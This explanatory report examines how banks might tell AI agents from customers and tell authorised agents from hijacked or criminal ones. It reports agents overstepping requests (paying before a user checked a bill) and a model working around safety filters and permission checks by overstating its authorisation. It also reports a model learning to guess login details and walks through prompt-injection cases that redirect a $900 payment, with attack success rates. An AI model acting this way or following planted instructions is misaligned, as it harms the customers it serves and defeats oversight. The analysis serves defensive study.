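Fayolle's team ran two agents, OpenClaw and Claude's Chrome extension, on its own laptops. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, both agents got past every defence the team tried, including Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background, and several Cloudflare tools. The tests ran in early 2026, and both the agents and the defences have probably changed since.

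*A Whole New World* (2025) notes that a website can look for traces of a browser extension, such as its unique ID or files it loads into the page. These traces do not show that the extension is clicking the bank's buttons, and may show only that the customer has installed it. An agent built into the browser may leave no such traces.

Behaviour is then the best remaining evidence, but a customer and an agent can share a session. The customer might log in, ask the agent to find a bill, then take over again to pay it. The Wang, Fayolle, Kang and Choudhary teams tested only sessions run entirely by a person or entirely by a program. To detect a handover, a bank would have to judge parts of a session separately, with less data for each.

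### How well detectors performed

The published results look very good at first sight.

| Study | Agents | People | Best result | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 runs each | 56 students, 546 sessions | Every test session classified correctly | None in about 109 test sessions |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents, plus older tools | The researchers, on two laptops | 99% classified correctly | No separate figure |
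| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 runs each | 30 people, using a researcher's laptop | Every session classified correctly | None of 30 |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude, 1,025 sessions | Recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs | Every agent session found | About 1% labelled as conventional bots |

Wang's, Fayolle's and Kang's classifiers had to name the agent, which is harder than a bank's first task of telling whether software is present. Confusing Claude with Gemini counted as an error, even though both are software. This explains some of the low scores for single signals. Fayolle's classifier was right for 60% of visits using the network address alone, 45% using the TLS fingerprint and 93% using browser settings. A bank that only wanted to detect software might do better with the same data.

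The results for people are less reassuring. All of Kang's participants used the same laptop, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that laptop. When the team removed the features most likely to identify a computer, the TLS score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Fayolle's human visitors were the researchers, using machines that also ran some of the agents, so the study's 99% result for people may not carry over to a bank whose customers own thousands of different devices.

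Wang's team had the most varied human data because the students used their own computers. But each student contributed about ten sessions, and the team does not report keeping each student's sessions together when it split the data into training and test sets. The classifier was therefore probably trained on other sessions from many of the people it was tested on.

A perfect score also means less when few people were tested. If a detector flags none of *n* independent human sessions, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. That is almost 3% for Wang's 109 test sessions and 10% for Kang's 30.

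Even a much lower false-alarm rate matters when agents are rare. Suppose a bank has one million sessions in a day and agents run 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 85% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would flag 850 agent sessions and 9,990 human sessions, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, but researchers would need to test the detector on some 30,000 human sessions without an error to show that it was that good.

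*Humanly* (2026) describes a system for monitoring how people write with AI. Its typing detector uses a cautious threshold so that it will rarely flag a person. The detector caught 85% of sessions in which OpenAI's Codex did the typing and flagged none of the people. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model given the same job, caught 90% of the agents but also flagged 5.9% of the people. These were writing tasks, which involve far more typing than a normal online banking session.

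Detectors also do worse on tasks they have not seen. Wang's team trained a classifier on two of three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum) and tested it on the third. When the classifier used only behaviour, its F1 score dropped from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser settings kept the score between 0.93 and 0.97. In some of the errors, the classifier may have mistaken one agent for another, but the drop suggests that a bank would need training examples from its own pages.

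Many bot detectors have only two categories, people and bots. Choudhary's team built four detectors of this type and trained them on human sessions and simulated conventional bots. Three each classified 30% to 39% of Claude's sessions as human. The fourth caught every Claude session, but the researchers think it relied on features that happened to be missing from the agents' sessions and might not stay missing. Adding a third category for agents solved the problem in their data. A bank with an older detector may therefore need to retrain it on agent sessions before trusting its results.

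Choudhary's improved detector also found every agent that tried to move more like a person, including some that replayed recorded human pointer movements. All of these agents used the same kind of automation software, so the result does not cover agents that work differently. Kang's team acknowledges that its method would miss an agent that perfectly imitated a person. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warned that newer models were already adding small variations to their pointer movements.

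Two of the Choudhary paper's six authors work at Kontext, a security company that may benefit from interest in detecting agents. The teams led by Wang, Fayolle and Kang list only universities and public research bodies as affiliations. None of the studies in the table tested Muse or Instinct, the two agents mentioned most in news about banks.

### CAPTCHAs

Websites used to deal with bots by using CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people could solve but computers couldn't. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, and later ones asked people to pick out pictures or drag a piece into place. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025), people solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every AI agent tested solved far fewer.

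The gap has since narrowed considerably. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70% for GPT-5.4 across ten types of puzzle. All three models solved every distorted-text puzzle, but success fell when the test also checked the movements that led to the answer. On the 4,000 puzzles in *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), three commercial models scored between 49% and 69%, a small model trained for the task scored 72%, and people scored 94%. Newer models are already available, so current rates are probably higher.

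A puzzle that stops 30% of agents and 6% of people is not a good test for a bank. It is even weaker against an agent that the customer has given account access, because the customer can solve the puzzle for it.

### What banks have disclosed about their methods

In October 2026, JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley said what they would block, but their statements, as reported in the press, did not explain how they recognise an agent or name any signals. Patents, suppliers' case studies or earlier descriptions of the banks' fraud systems may give more detail, though they would not necessarily show what the banks now use against AI agents.

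Schwab's daily counts of blocked attempts list each agent separately, which is the most useful clue to how firms detect them. Schwab could be telling agents apart by what they declare themselves to be, by known network addresses or by the fixed settings of a cloud browser, all of which would work best for agents running on their operators' servers. It has not described its method, and it may also be using the agents' behaviour.

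Banks have good reason to keep the details private, since a published list of signals would help anyone trying to evade detection. But this also prevents outsiders from checking how many agents a bank misses or how many customers it mistakes for agents. Mills gives no error rates for any bank.

Unlike the academic researchers, banks may hold years of records for the same customer, including devices, login times and perhaps typing rhythm. A session that looks fairly normal for people in general could still be very unusual for that customer. This might help banks detect agents in the customer's own browser, where the device and connection do not reveal the agent. None of the 2026 tests had such records, so they do not show how much this would help.

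## Telling an authorised agent from a straying, hijacked or criminal one

Even a perfect bot detector would group a customer's agent that is following instructions with a thief's program, because software drives both sessions. To judge whether a payment is legitimate, the bank also needs to know who sent the agent and what that person asked it to do.

### One $900 transfer, four explanations

Suppose an agent in a cloud browser logs in with a customer's correct password and code, adds a new payee and sends $900. She may have hired a plumber and asked the agent to pay the $900 invoice in her email, in which case the agent did what she asked.

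A straying agent goes further than its user asked. For example, a customer might tell her agent to fill in a payment to her plumber and leave it for her to check. The agent sends the money to the right plumber, but does so before she has looked at the bill.

With a hijacked agent, she did ask for the plumber's payment. But while the agent searches her email for the invoice, it opens an attacker's message containing an instruction to use a different account number. The agent follows the instruction, and the attacker gets the $900.

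The customer may also have no agent. Instead, a thief has obtained her password, tricked her into reading out a code, and given both to his own agent, which pays an account he controls.

| | What the bank sees | What it would need to know | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient agent | Correct login from a cloud browser, new payee, $900 | The customer asked for this payment | The customer and the agent's operator |
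| Straying agent | The same, with the same payee | She asked only for a draft | The customer and the operator |
| Hijacked agent | The same steps, with a different account number | The number came from planted text | The operator, if it logs what the agent reads |
| Criminal's agent | The same steps, with a payee the thief chose | She did not send an agent | The customer |

Studying the session more closely does not help to separate the obedient agent from the straying one. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations according to how likely it is under each:

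odds after = odds before × P(evidence if straying) / P(evidence if obedient)

The server receives essentially the same requests whether or not an agent has strayed, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The bank can rely only on its prior estimate of how often agents stray.

Cases can also fall between these four. If the plumber's invoice is forged but contains no instructions meant for an agent, an agent that pays it has done what the customer asked, and a person might have made the same mistake. A customer who says "sort out my bills" has not made clear whether the agent may pay them, so even a full record of the conversation might not show whether an agent that paid them had strayed.

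### How often planted text works

Prompt injection works because an AI model receives the customer's request and the contents of web pages in much the same form, and nothing reliably marks which parts are instructions. Researchers measure the danger by giving an agent an ordinary task, planting an attack in what it will read, and counting how often it carries out the attacker's goal.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models as agents on 1,024 tasks, using planted text that a working browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The text was first used unchanged. When an attack failed, other AI models rewrote it based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 tries in total. Some of the team work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser.

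In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) wrote attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers and tried them on mock websites, including one for a bank.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test with 110 browser scenarios and ten tries at each. Testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic ran the test with its safeguards off and again in "auto mode", which filters suspicious incoming text and blocks dangerous actions.

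| Test | Models | Attack | Added defences | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Seven models | Text from live sites, unchanged | None | 0.5% to 4% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | The same seven | The same text, rewritten after each failure | None | 31% to 95% of tasks |
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Hand-written | None | 0 of 140 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Developed against an older Claude | None | 29 of 1,100 tries, in 10 of 110 scenarios |
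| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | The same | Auto mode | 0 of 1,100 tries |

The attacker's effort explains much of the spread. An attack text that almost always fails as written can succeed after repeated rewriting, so Chen's team concludes that replaying old attacks understates the risk. Nobody had tuned Saban's attacks in this way, and he thinks the high rates in other papers come mostly from wording found by automated search. He also tried a simple automated search, which failed in all 100 runs but had only five tries at each combination of task and attack. His count of 140 excludes a balance check on the mock bank, because the correct balance changed during the experiment. Two attacks succeeded there by making the agent stop early.

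An attacker who wants $900 needs the agent to act, not just give a wrong answer. Chen's team reports attacks with such goals separately. After rewriting, these attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 29% with GPT-5.5 and 59% to 91% with the other five models. The category covers many kinds of changes besides payments, but it still shows that the customer's risk depends on which model runs her agent, which the bank often doesn't know. None of the models in the table is identified as the one behind Muse or Instinct.

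Anthropic argues that real attackers can rarely tune an attack so closely, because they don't know the exact system and repeated attempts may give them away. This is probably less true of a consumer product, since anyone can open an account and test attacks in private. An attacker can also send the same message to many people. If 10,000 agents read it and it works on 0.5% of them, there would be about 50 victims.

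The result for auto mode is encouraging, but ten tries at the same scenario are not independent, so counting scenarios is safer than counting tries. Zero successful attacks in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%. The testers had also developed the attacks in advance. An attacker that adapted its methods still succeeded 1% of the time against an earlier Claude browser extension with improved safeguards, a rate that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk.

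Attack success rates can change quickly from one model to the next. Saban cites Anthropic's own browser tests, in which the rate fell from 49% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.3% with Sonnet 4.6. But in his coding tests, Sonnet 4.6 followed one type of hand-written attack every time, so resistance in a browser may not carry over to other work.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have passed 98% after about 20 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

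Agents that start to follow planted text do not always complete the attacker's task. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a small open-weight model with warnings added to its instructions. The model began to follow malicious pop-ups in 97% to 98% of runs but completed the attacker's task in only 35% to 38%. The researchers' own attack pages succeeded 16% to 89% of the time, depending on the defence. In a bank account, an unfinished attack might leave a new payee and no payment, but people also abandon payments halfway, so this pattern alone would not prove that an agent had been hijacked.

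The agent's operator may be able to find planted text afterwards by having a model check the pages in the agent's log. When a model in Chen's study followed an injection, the same model recognised it as an attack in a separate test 74% of the time. Such a check could also raise many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model in the study, flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages.

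Better models and filters may not eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### How often agents go beyond the request

Straying is harder to measure, because testers must first decide what the user meant. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes a harmless example. He asked Claude Fable 5 to look into an unwanted scrollbar in his software and left his computer. When he came back, the agent was opening windows in his own browser to examine the problem, although he had not told it to use one. An equally persistent agent with access to a bank account could make a payment that the user had only asked it to prepare.

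Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model behind Fable 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, it was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

A completion is a single output of the model, and a long task may need hundreds. If each of 100 completions had an independent 0.01% risk, the risk for the whole task would be about 1%. The per-completion figure also covers only certain kinds of overstepping, and only the cases that monitoring caught. There seems to be no comparable public figure for how often consumer agents make payments nobody asked for.

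Training can make this kind of behaviour more common. Some of Anthropic's computer-use exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and it began to do so in other exercises. Anthropic removed the exercises from later training. If an agent did this at a bank, the bank would see a series of wrong passwords and might reasonably suspect a thief, even though the customer had sent the agent.

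### What criminals have done with agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a research note in September 2026 on a criminal campaign that used AI agents. The note, as reported by Hong, describes three open-source agents that allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. It calls the capability "already commoditized" and advises companies to plan for such attacks, especially on shops and payment systems.

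The findings came from Gambit Security, which could study the campaign because the criminal had left his servers open to the internet. According to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), he attacked up to 100 companies between 10 and 15 September. His agents looked for weaknesses, broke into websites and installed code that copied card details as shoppers paid. About 488,000 of the stolen records belonged to American cardholders.

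*AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) attributes the attacks to a single operator. Gambit put the cost of using the agents at $3.13 to $79.31 per company, and *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) gives a typical figure of about $25. The reports differ on some of the AI models, but both InternetUA and Constantin name Claude, which is not open-source. The Alliance therefore probably used "open-source" to describe the agent software rather than every model it used.

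A similar case followed in November. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found an operator's exposed server with 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors. SOCRadar had only medium confidence that agents carried out the theft itself.

Neither campaign involved an agent logging in to a customer's bank account with a stolen password. Card numbers let a thief attempt purchases but not log in to online banking. The campaigns are good evidence that one person can cheaply direct agents against many targets. They make the criminal version of the $900 transfer more plausible but do not show that it has happened.

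### When an agent phones the bank

Mills gives no number for the calls that agents made to call centres and does not describe how staff recognised them.

Suppose the agent phones the bank and asks an employee to send the $900. Correct answers to security questions show that the caller has the customer's information, which she may have given to the agent or a thief may have stolen. A matching phone number is better evidence, although callers can sometimes fake the number the bank sees.

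Some phone systems compare the caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer. An assistant with a stock synthetic voice will probably fail this check even if the customer sent it. A clone of the customer's voice might pass, whether the customer or a thief supplied it. A match therefore doesn't show that the customer is speaking or wants the payment.

Other systems look for signs of synthetic speech, which are harder to detect in poor phone audio. These systems may establish that a machine produced the voice, but not who is using the machine. Some customers with disabilities speak through a text-to-speech device, so an employee who hung up on every synthetic voice would deny them phone service.

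An employee can also ask the agent what the customer told it to do, but the answer is not independent evidence. A hijacked agent might repeat the attacker's instruction as if the customer had given it, and a straying agent might overstate its permission, as Anthropic's model sometimes did. The employee has a better chance of reaching the customer by calling a number the bank already has on file, provided the call doesn't go to the agent and a thief hasn't changed or taken over the number.

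### Can banks really not tell?

The executives in Mills's report claim that it is hard to tell one agent from another, and hard to know whether the customer authorised an agent and what the agent did. The evidence for the second difficulty is stronger than for the first.

The academic tests and Schwab's daily counts suggest that it is often possible to tell one agent from another, though an individual bank may lack the tools. A bank that recognises the product can't tell from that alone who is using it, because a thief can subscribe to the same assistant as the customer.

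The claim is strongest when comparing an obedient agent with a straying one. If both pay the same plumber the same amount, nothing in the session shows that the straying agent's customer wanted to check the bill first. A bank can notice that a payment is unusual for her, but many legitimate payments are unusual too, such as those to plumbers, whom people hire only occasionally.

A hijacked agent sends the money to someone else, so the bank has more evidence to check. It can check whether the name on the receiving account matches the payee's name, if it has access to that information, and whether other customers have reported the account. Suppose 1% of agents' payments to new payees go to attackers or thieves, and the receiving account has earlier reports in 20% of those cases but in only 0.1% of honest payments. A report would then raise the probability of theft from 1% to about 67%. The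 bank would still miss four out of five thefts, and it would not know whether a hijacked agent or a criminal's agent had made the payment.

Banks have also long looked for signs of theft, such as a login from a new device followed by a change of phone number and a large transfer. That sequence is suspicious whether a person or an agent does it. Agents have made some other signs less reliable. One cloud service logging in to hundreds of unrelated accounts used to suggest an attack, but a popular assistant may now produce the same pattern. A cloud login stands out more if the customer normally uses an agent in her own browser.

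An agent's behaviour can sometimes reveal its likely purpose, even to someone who cannot see the user's instructions. HUMAN Security, a security vendor, described an agent it identified as Perplexity's Comet that tried to add eleven different cards to one retail account over two days. This pattern matches card testing, in which a criminal tries one card after another to find one that works, and an ordinary shopper would have little reason to ask for it. The $900 transfer is harder to interpret because it is a single payment with a plausible innocent explanation.

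SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that another security company, Darwinium, sells what it calls "agent intent intelligence", which evaluates an agent's behaviour as well as its identity. To test such a product, a bank would need sessions where it already knew what the customer had asked for, including some where the agent strayed or was hijacked. A system that recognised criminals well could still miss an agent that strayed, for example by paying the plumber too early.

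### Evidence that would separate the cases

The most useful addition would be a record, made before the agent acted, of what the customer asked for. For the plumber, it would show whether she had asked for a payment or only a draft, and ideally the payee, amount and date. It would need to contain her own words or choices, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

A log of what the agent read and did would show where the account number came from. If the number was on the plumber's invoice, the bank could rule out the planted message. If it came from another email, someone could examine that email for planted text. The bank can inspect text on its own pages, such as a payment reference that an outsider wrote, but it normally cannot see the customer's mailbox or the other sites the agent visited.

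If the bank could verify which company operates the agent, it would know whom to ask for these records. To tell the customer's agent from a thief's, the bank would also need the operator to show that the customer herself had opened the account with the agent service or linked her bank account to it. The customer could settle some cases by confirming the payee and amount before the money leaves, though she may not notice a changed account number.

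These records would still leave some doubt, because an operator may have reasons to present its agent's conduct favourably, and a customer may remember her request differently once someone has to bear a loss. Logs can also contain private emails unrelated to the payment, but a bank would rarely need the full logs. For the $900 transfer, it could ask for only the original request and the source of the account number.

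## Choosing a response to a suspected agent

Suppose a large bank has 10 million logins a day, and AI agents make 5,000 of them, or 1 in 2,000. (The figures in this example are invented.) A detector that catches 95% of the agent logins and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 9,995,000 human ones will raise 4,750 correct alarms and 49,975 false ones a day, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are right.

Detectors usually give each session a score, and the bank chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A higher threshold might catch 80% of agents and wrongly flag 0.01% of people.

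| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agents caught | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Agents missed | 250 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 49,975 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.7% | 80% |

The loose setting catches 750 more agents and flags about 49,000 more people, or 65 people for each extra agent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the bank does after an alarm. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is right, a response makes sense when

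*p* × (benefit of stopping an agent) > (1 − *p*) × (harm to a person)

Under the loose setting, the benefit of stopping an agent must be at least 10.5 times the harm of treating a person as one, but under the strict setting it need only be a quarter of that harm.

The bank can also use both thresholds together. Agents run about four in five sessions above the strict threshold, which may justify a firm response. People run 98.5% of the sessions that pass only the loose threshold, so the bank should limit its response there to something a person wouldn't mind much.

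### What the mistakes cost

A missed agent often does no harm, because it may be doing what its customer asked. If 1% of the 5,000 agents were hijacked or belonged to criminals, and the detector caught them as often as it caught other agents, the loose setting would stop seven or eight more harmful agents a day than the strict one. It would also flag about 6,500 people for each extra harmful agent it stopped. One harmful agent can empty an account, so the bank might still accept that many false flags if the response were mild enough.

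False alarms affect people who did nothing unusual, such as a tenant paying rent on the day it is due. False alarms also cost the bank money. If a tenth of the people flagged under the loose setting phoned the bank, and each call cost $10, the bank would spend about $18 million a year on the calls.

A detector that relies on typing and pointer movement is likely to flag some disabled customers repeatedly, because the way they use a computer can look like automation. A blind customer who uses a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, moves between headings and fields with the keyboard and may never touch the mouse. Someone with limited use of their hands may click buttons by voice or dictate text, which arrives in a field all at once. Password managers cause a similar problem on login pages, but their users normally type and click like anyone else afterwards.

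An average error rate can hide this. Suppose 1% of the human logins come from people who use assistive software, and the loose setting flags 30% of those logins. That produces about 30,000 false alarms a day, 60% of the total, yet the overall false-alarm rate is still 0.5% because the rate for everyone else is only 0.2%. A bank therefore needs to test its detector separately on users of assistive software and offer them a lasting fix. For example, it could let customers confirm once that they use a screen reader, then give less weight to pointer movement in their sessions while still checking the device and any risky payments.

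Blocking a suspected agent can harm a disabled customer even when the bank's suspicion is correct. Someone who finds the bank's website hard to use may rely on an agent to read statements and fill in forms, and without it could be left dependent on a relative or the telephone.

### From watching to a forced password change

| Response | Effect on an agent | Effect on a person wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
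| Watch | None at first | Nothing visible |
| Step-up check | Stops it unless it or the customer can pass the check | A short delay, or no access if their phone is elsewhere |
| View-only session | It can read but not pay or change details | No payments until they prove who they are |
| Hold on new payees and transfers | Its payments wait | A late payment |
| Refused login | Keeps it out of online banking | No online access, perhaps a call or a branch visit |
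| Forced password change | Makes the shared password useless | A new password to set up on every device |

Watching means keeping fuller records of the session and examining its payments more closely. It suits sessions that pass only the loose threshold. The bank can also use it to measure its errors by asking a sample of flagged customers whether they had used an agent. Some would not say, but even a rough error rate based on their answers would be better than one from a laboratory. But watching doesn't stop a payment, and customers may object to the extra data the bank collects.

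A step-up check takes most people little effort, but people who get them often learn to approve them without reading, which helps a thief who triggers one. A code sent by text or email is also as easy to share during a step-up check as at login.

In a view-only session, the bank's server rejects requests to pay someone, add a payee or change contact details. Hiding the buttons isn't enough, because an agent may work from the page's underlying code. Mills reports that most banks have allowed read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, and that they give it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. The restriction stops a thief from moving money in that session, but the thief can still read statements and use them to make a later scam more convincing.

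A hold is more severe because it applies to the whole account. If the bank delays transfers to new payees for a day, the delay also affects a customer who gives up on the website and phones instead. But it gives the customer time to notice a mistake. In the earlier example of the $900 payment to a plumber, the customer could cancel before the money left if she wanted to check the bill first, or if her agent had picked up an attacker's account number. This works only if the bank notifies her through a channel the agent doesn't control.

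JPMorgan, Citi and Schwab refuse the login when they detect an outside agent. This stops harmless and harmful agents alike, which helps a bank that can't tell an agent following its user's instructions from one departing from them. But the bank acts before it has seen what the visitor wants to do, so a person mistaken for an agent while checking a balance is refused just like an agent about to empty the account.

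A forced password change makes most sense when the bank has evidence that someone else holds the password. The bank must also end open sessions and clear its list of remembered devices, or the agent may stay logged in. Even then, the customer can give the agent the new password. If the agent reads the customer's email and the bank sends reset links there, the agent may be able to set the new password itself.

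The most sensible policy for most banks is probably to monitor a session when they are unsure whether it is an agent's, restrict payments when an agent is more likely, and reserve the two harshest responses for sessions with signs of theft. Customers could still see their balances after most false alarms. The bank would have to accept that some unvetted agents use customers' passwords to read accounts, which several large banks have ruled out.

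### Passkeys and confirmation on a separate device

A bank could make a shared password less useful to an agent by replacing it with a passkey, which the customer can't easily hand over, and by adding a separate confirmation that shows the customer what a payment will do before the money leaves.

When a customer creates a passkey, her phone, computer or password manager makes a pair of keys for the bank's website. The device or password manager keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one. At each login, the bank sends a new random number. The customer unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and her device uses it to sign the number. The bank then checks the signature with the public key. She never types a secret into the site or reads one out, and because the passkey works only on the bank's real web address, a fake site can't collect a signature that the bank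 would accept.

An agent in a cloud browser has no passkey by default. The customer can sometimes log in on another computer by scanning a code with her phone. But the standard method also uses Bluetooth to check that the two devices are close together, so it fails when the browser is in a distant data centre.

The protection weakens if the agent controls where the passkey is stored. Many passkeys sync between devices through a password manager, and a customer who connects that manager to her agent might let it sign in without her. An agent that operates her whole computer may be able to enter the PIN if she has told it the number. If the agent runs in her own browser, she can log in with the passkey herself and then let the agent take over, which the passkey does not prevent. Banks also tend to keep the old password as a fallback for customers who lose their phones, and an agent can use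 it unless the bank protects it as strongly as the passkey.

A separate confirmation comes later, at the time of payment. After the agent or customer enters the transfer in the browser, the bank's server sends the amount and payee it received to an app on a phone the customer registered earlier. The customer reads the details and approves or declines. The phone signs the answer together with those details, so nobody can reuse an approval for a different payment. The bank sends the money only if the signed details match the transfer.

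For the $900 transfer, this would catch the agent that paid before the customer had checked the bill, if she read the message. If a thief had sent the agent, she would see a payment she knew nothing about. A hijacked agent is harder to catch because it may have entered the plumber's name with the attacker's account number, and few people know their plumber's account number. The confirmation would be much more useful if it showed the name the receiving bank has on file for the account.

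This check fails if the agent can also operate the phone, because the approval may not come from the customer. Some agents may have permission to read the phone's screen and press buttons, and some computers can display and control a nearby phone. Asking for a face or fingerprint scan helps, unless the app also accepts a passcode that the agent knows. A bank could refuse approvals while another app has permission to read the screen, but Android screen readers use the same permission, so this rule could lock out blind customers. A small hardware device or a call to a number on file would be better for some blind customers and for people without a smartphone.

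Confirmation has a big advantage over everything in the table because the bank doesn't have to detect the agent first. If the bank asks every customer to confirm every payment to a new payee, there are no false alarms, but everybody faces a short delay. Confirmation would also meet Bank of America's demand that a person approve money leaving an account.

### Planning for the "day after"

Mills gives no details of the "day after" plans that banks are preparing. One of her sources warned that money alone may not solve the problem, because the technology changes quickly and keeps revealing new weaknesses.

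An obvious scenario to plan for is a break-in at a company that runs agents and stores its users' bank passwords. The bank would need to end sessions, cancel remembered devices, make customers change their passwords and hold outgoing payments, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of accounts in one night. It would also try to recall payments already sent. A faulty software update that made one popular agent repeat payments would call for a narrower response, because the customers' passwords would still be safe.

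Restoring access may be the slower part. Suppose 200,000 customers have to change their passwords and 5% need help. At ten minutes a call, that is almost 1,700 hours of staff time, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts. Thieves would probably call too, pretending to be locked-out customers, so the bank could not safely relax its identity checks to shorten the queue.

The bank would first need a list of the affected customers. The agent's operator should have one but might be slow to share it, or might not know which accounts the intruder had reached. The bank could start with its own list if it had been recording suspected agents and which product each seemed to be. If it had only refused logins, it would have records of the agents it caught but little information about those that got through.

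### Does blocking push agents to hide?

Blocking affects customers, agent companies and the bank's own data. A customer whose cloud agent can't log in may give up, connect the agent through an aggregator, or switch to an agent in her own browser, which the bank is much less likely to notice. Agent companies may also stop identifying themselves.

There is no public evidence yet that the October blocks have led agents to evade detection at banks. Evasion is plausible, since some agents in academic tests from earlier in 2026 already sent their traffic through home internet connections or offered "stealth" modes. But those features predate the banks' announcements, and their makers may have built them for shops and social networks, many of which also block bots.

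A block will probably affect some companies more than others. Meta is well known, does other business with banks and could lose a lot in court, so it has strong reasons to respect a clear refusal. A small developer or the author of a free tool has fewer reasons to do so. A block could therefore remove the agents that are easiest for a bank to deal with and leave the rest.

A fall in blocked logins could mean that customers have lost interest in agents or that the agents are evading detection. To find out which, the bank could track the customers whose agents it blocked and count how many later linked an app through an aggregator, how many stopped using agents, and how many began to have sessions with software-like behaviour on their usual laptops. It could also ask these customers directly.

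Banks still have reason to block agents even if some hide. Blocking makes unvetted access inconvenient, which may keep most customers from trying it, and a bank can't safely allow everything it might fail to detect. But agents that hide also strengthen the argument for offering an approved way in, since an operator that has one gains less from disguise.

### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

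Critics have another explanation for the blocks. Banks pay little or no interest on checking accounts and earn more by lending or investing the money. Moving spare cash elsewhere is a nuisance, so most customers don't do it. An agent could do it for them every day, and banks would then have to pay more for deposits or lose them.

*Global Banking Annual Review 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey (Dallerup, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), describes how this would work. The agent would monitor balances, compare rates at different institutions, move idle cash to an account that pays more and return it in time for bills. The customer might only have to give one instruction, such as to keep $1,000 in checking and put the rest in savings. Net interest income, roughly what banks earn on loans and investments minus what they pay for deposits and other funding, makes up about 60% of retail banks' revenue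 worldwide.

The Financial Times linked the October restrictions to this fear. According to Albu's summary of a report by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, the average US checking account pays 0.1%, while an agent could find accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. At those rates, $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual profit.

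The $47 billion is close to a worst case. It assumes the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, including money customers need for next week's bills. Paying it on a quarter of the balances would cost about $12 billion. The comparison with profits also overstates the damage, because the profits are after tax and the interest would reduce the banks' tax bill. Even so, $12 billion a year would be enough reason for the three banks to dislike agents that move money.

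Past experience suggests that convenience matters more than the interest rate when people decide whether to move their money. According to the newsletter article *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*, people in China knew before 2013 that they could earn more than their banks paid, but many moved their money only after a fund called Yu'e Bao let them do it with one tap in an app they already had. At least a third of the population eventually used the fund, and banks' margins shrank. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* says American banks withstood competition from money market accounts between 1971 and 1983 because they kept their relationships with customers. It describes agents as a much more dangerous threat.

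How soon this might happen is less clear. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Slok may be a little premature. In the November edition of McKinsey's review, Kapoor, Ledbetter and colleagues (2026) report that US banks' interest margins rose slightly in 2025 and that the industry's overall margins were broadly stable in 2026. Most of those figures predate Muse's launch in September, so they show only that agents hadn't yet done visible damage.

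JPMorgan and Bank of America gave the banks' public reply in October, saying that outside agents put clients at risk and that liability for the agents' payments is unsettled. Tests of prompt injection support this reply, as does the fact that a login can't limit an agent to viewing balances. But the banks have no published case of an agent causing a loss in a customer's account. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* cites $12.5 billion in fraud losses that US consumers reported for 2024, but that total covers every kind of fraud and doesn't show how much agents would add.

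Several facts that people cite for one side fit both:

- Banks told regulators that agents could move idle deposits. This shows that they had thought about the money, but a bank with no selfish motive would also warn its regulator about a possible loss of funding.
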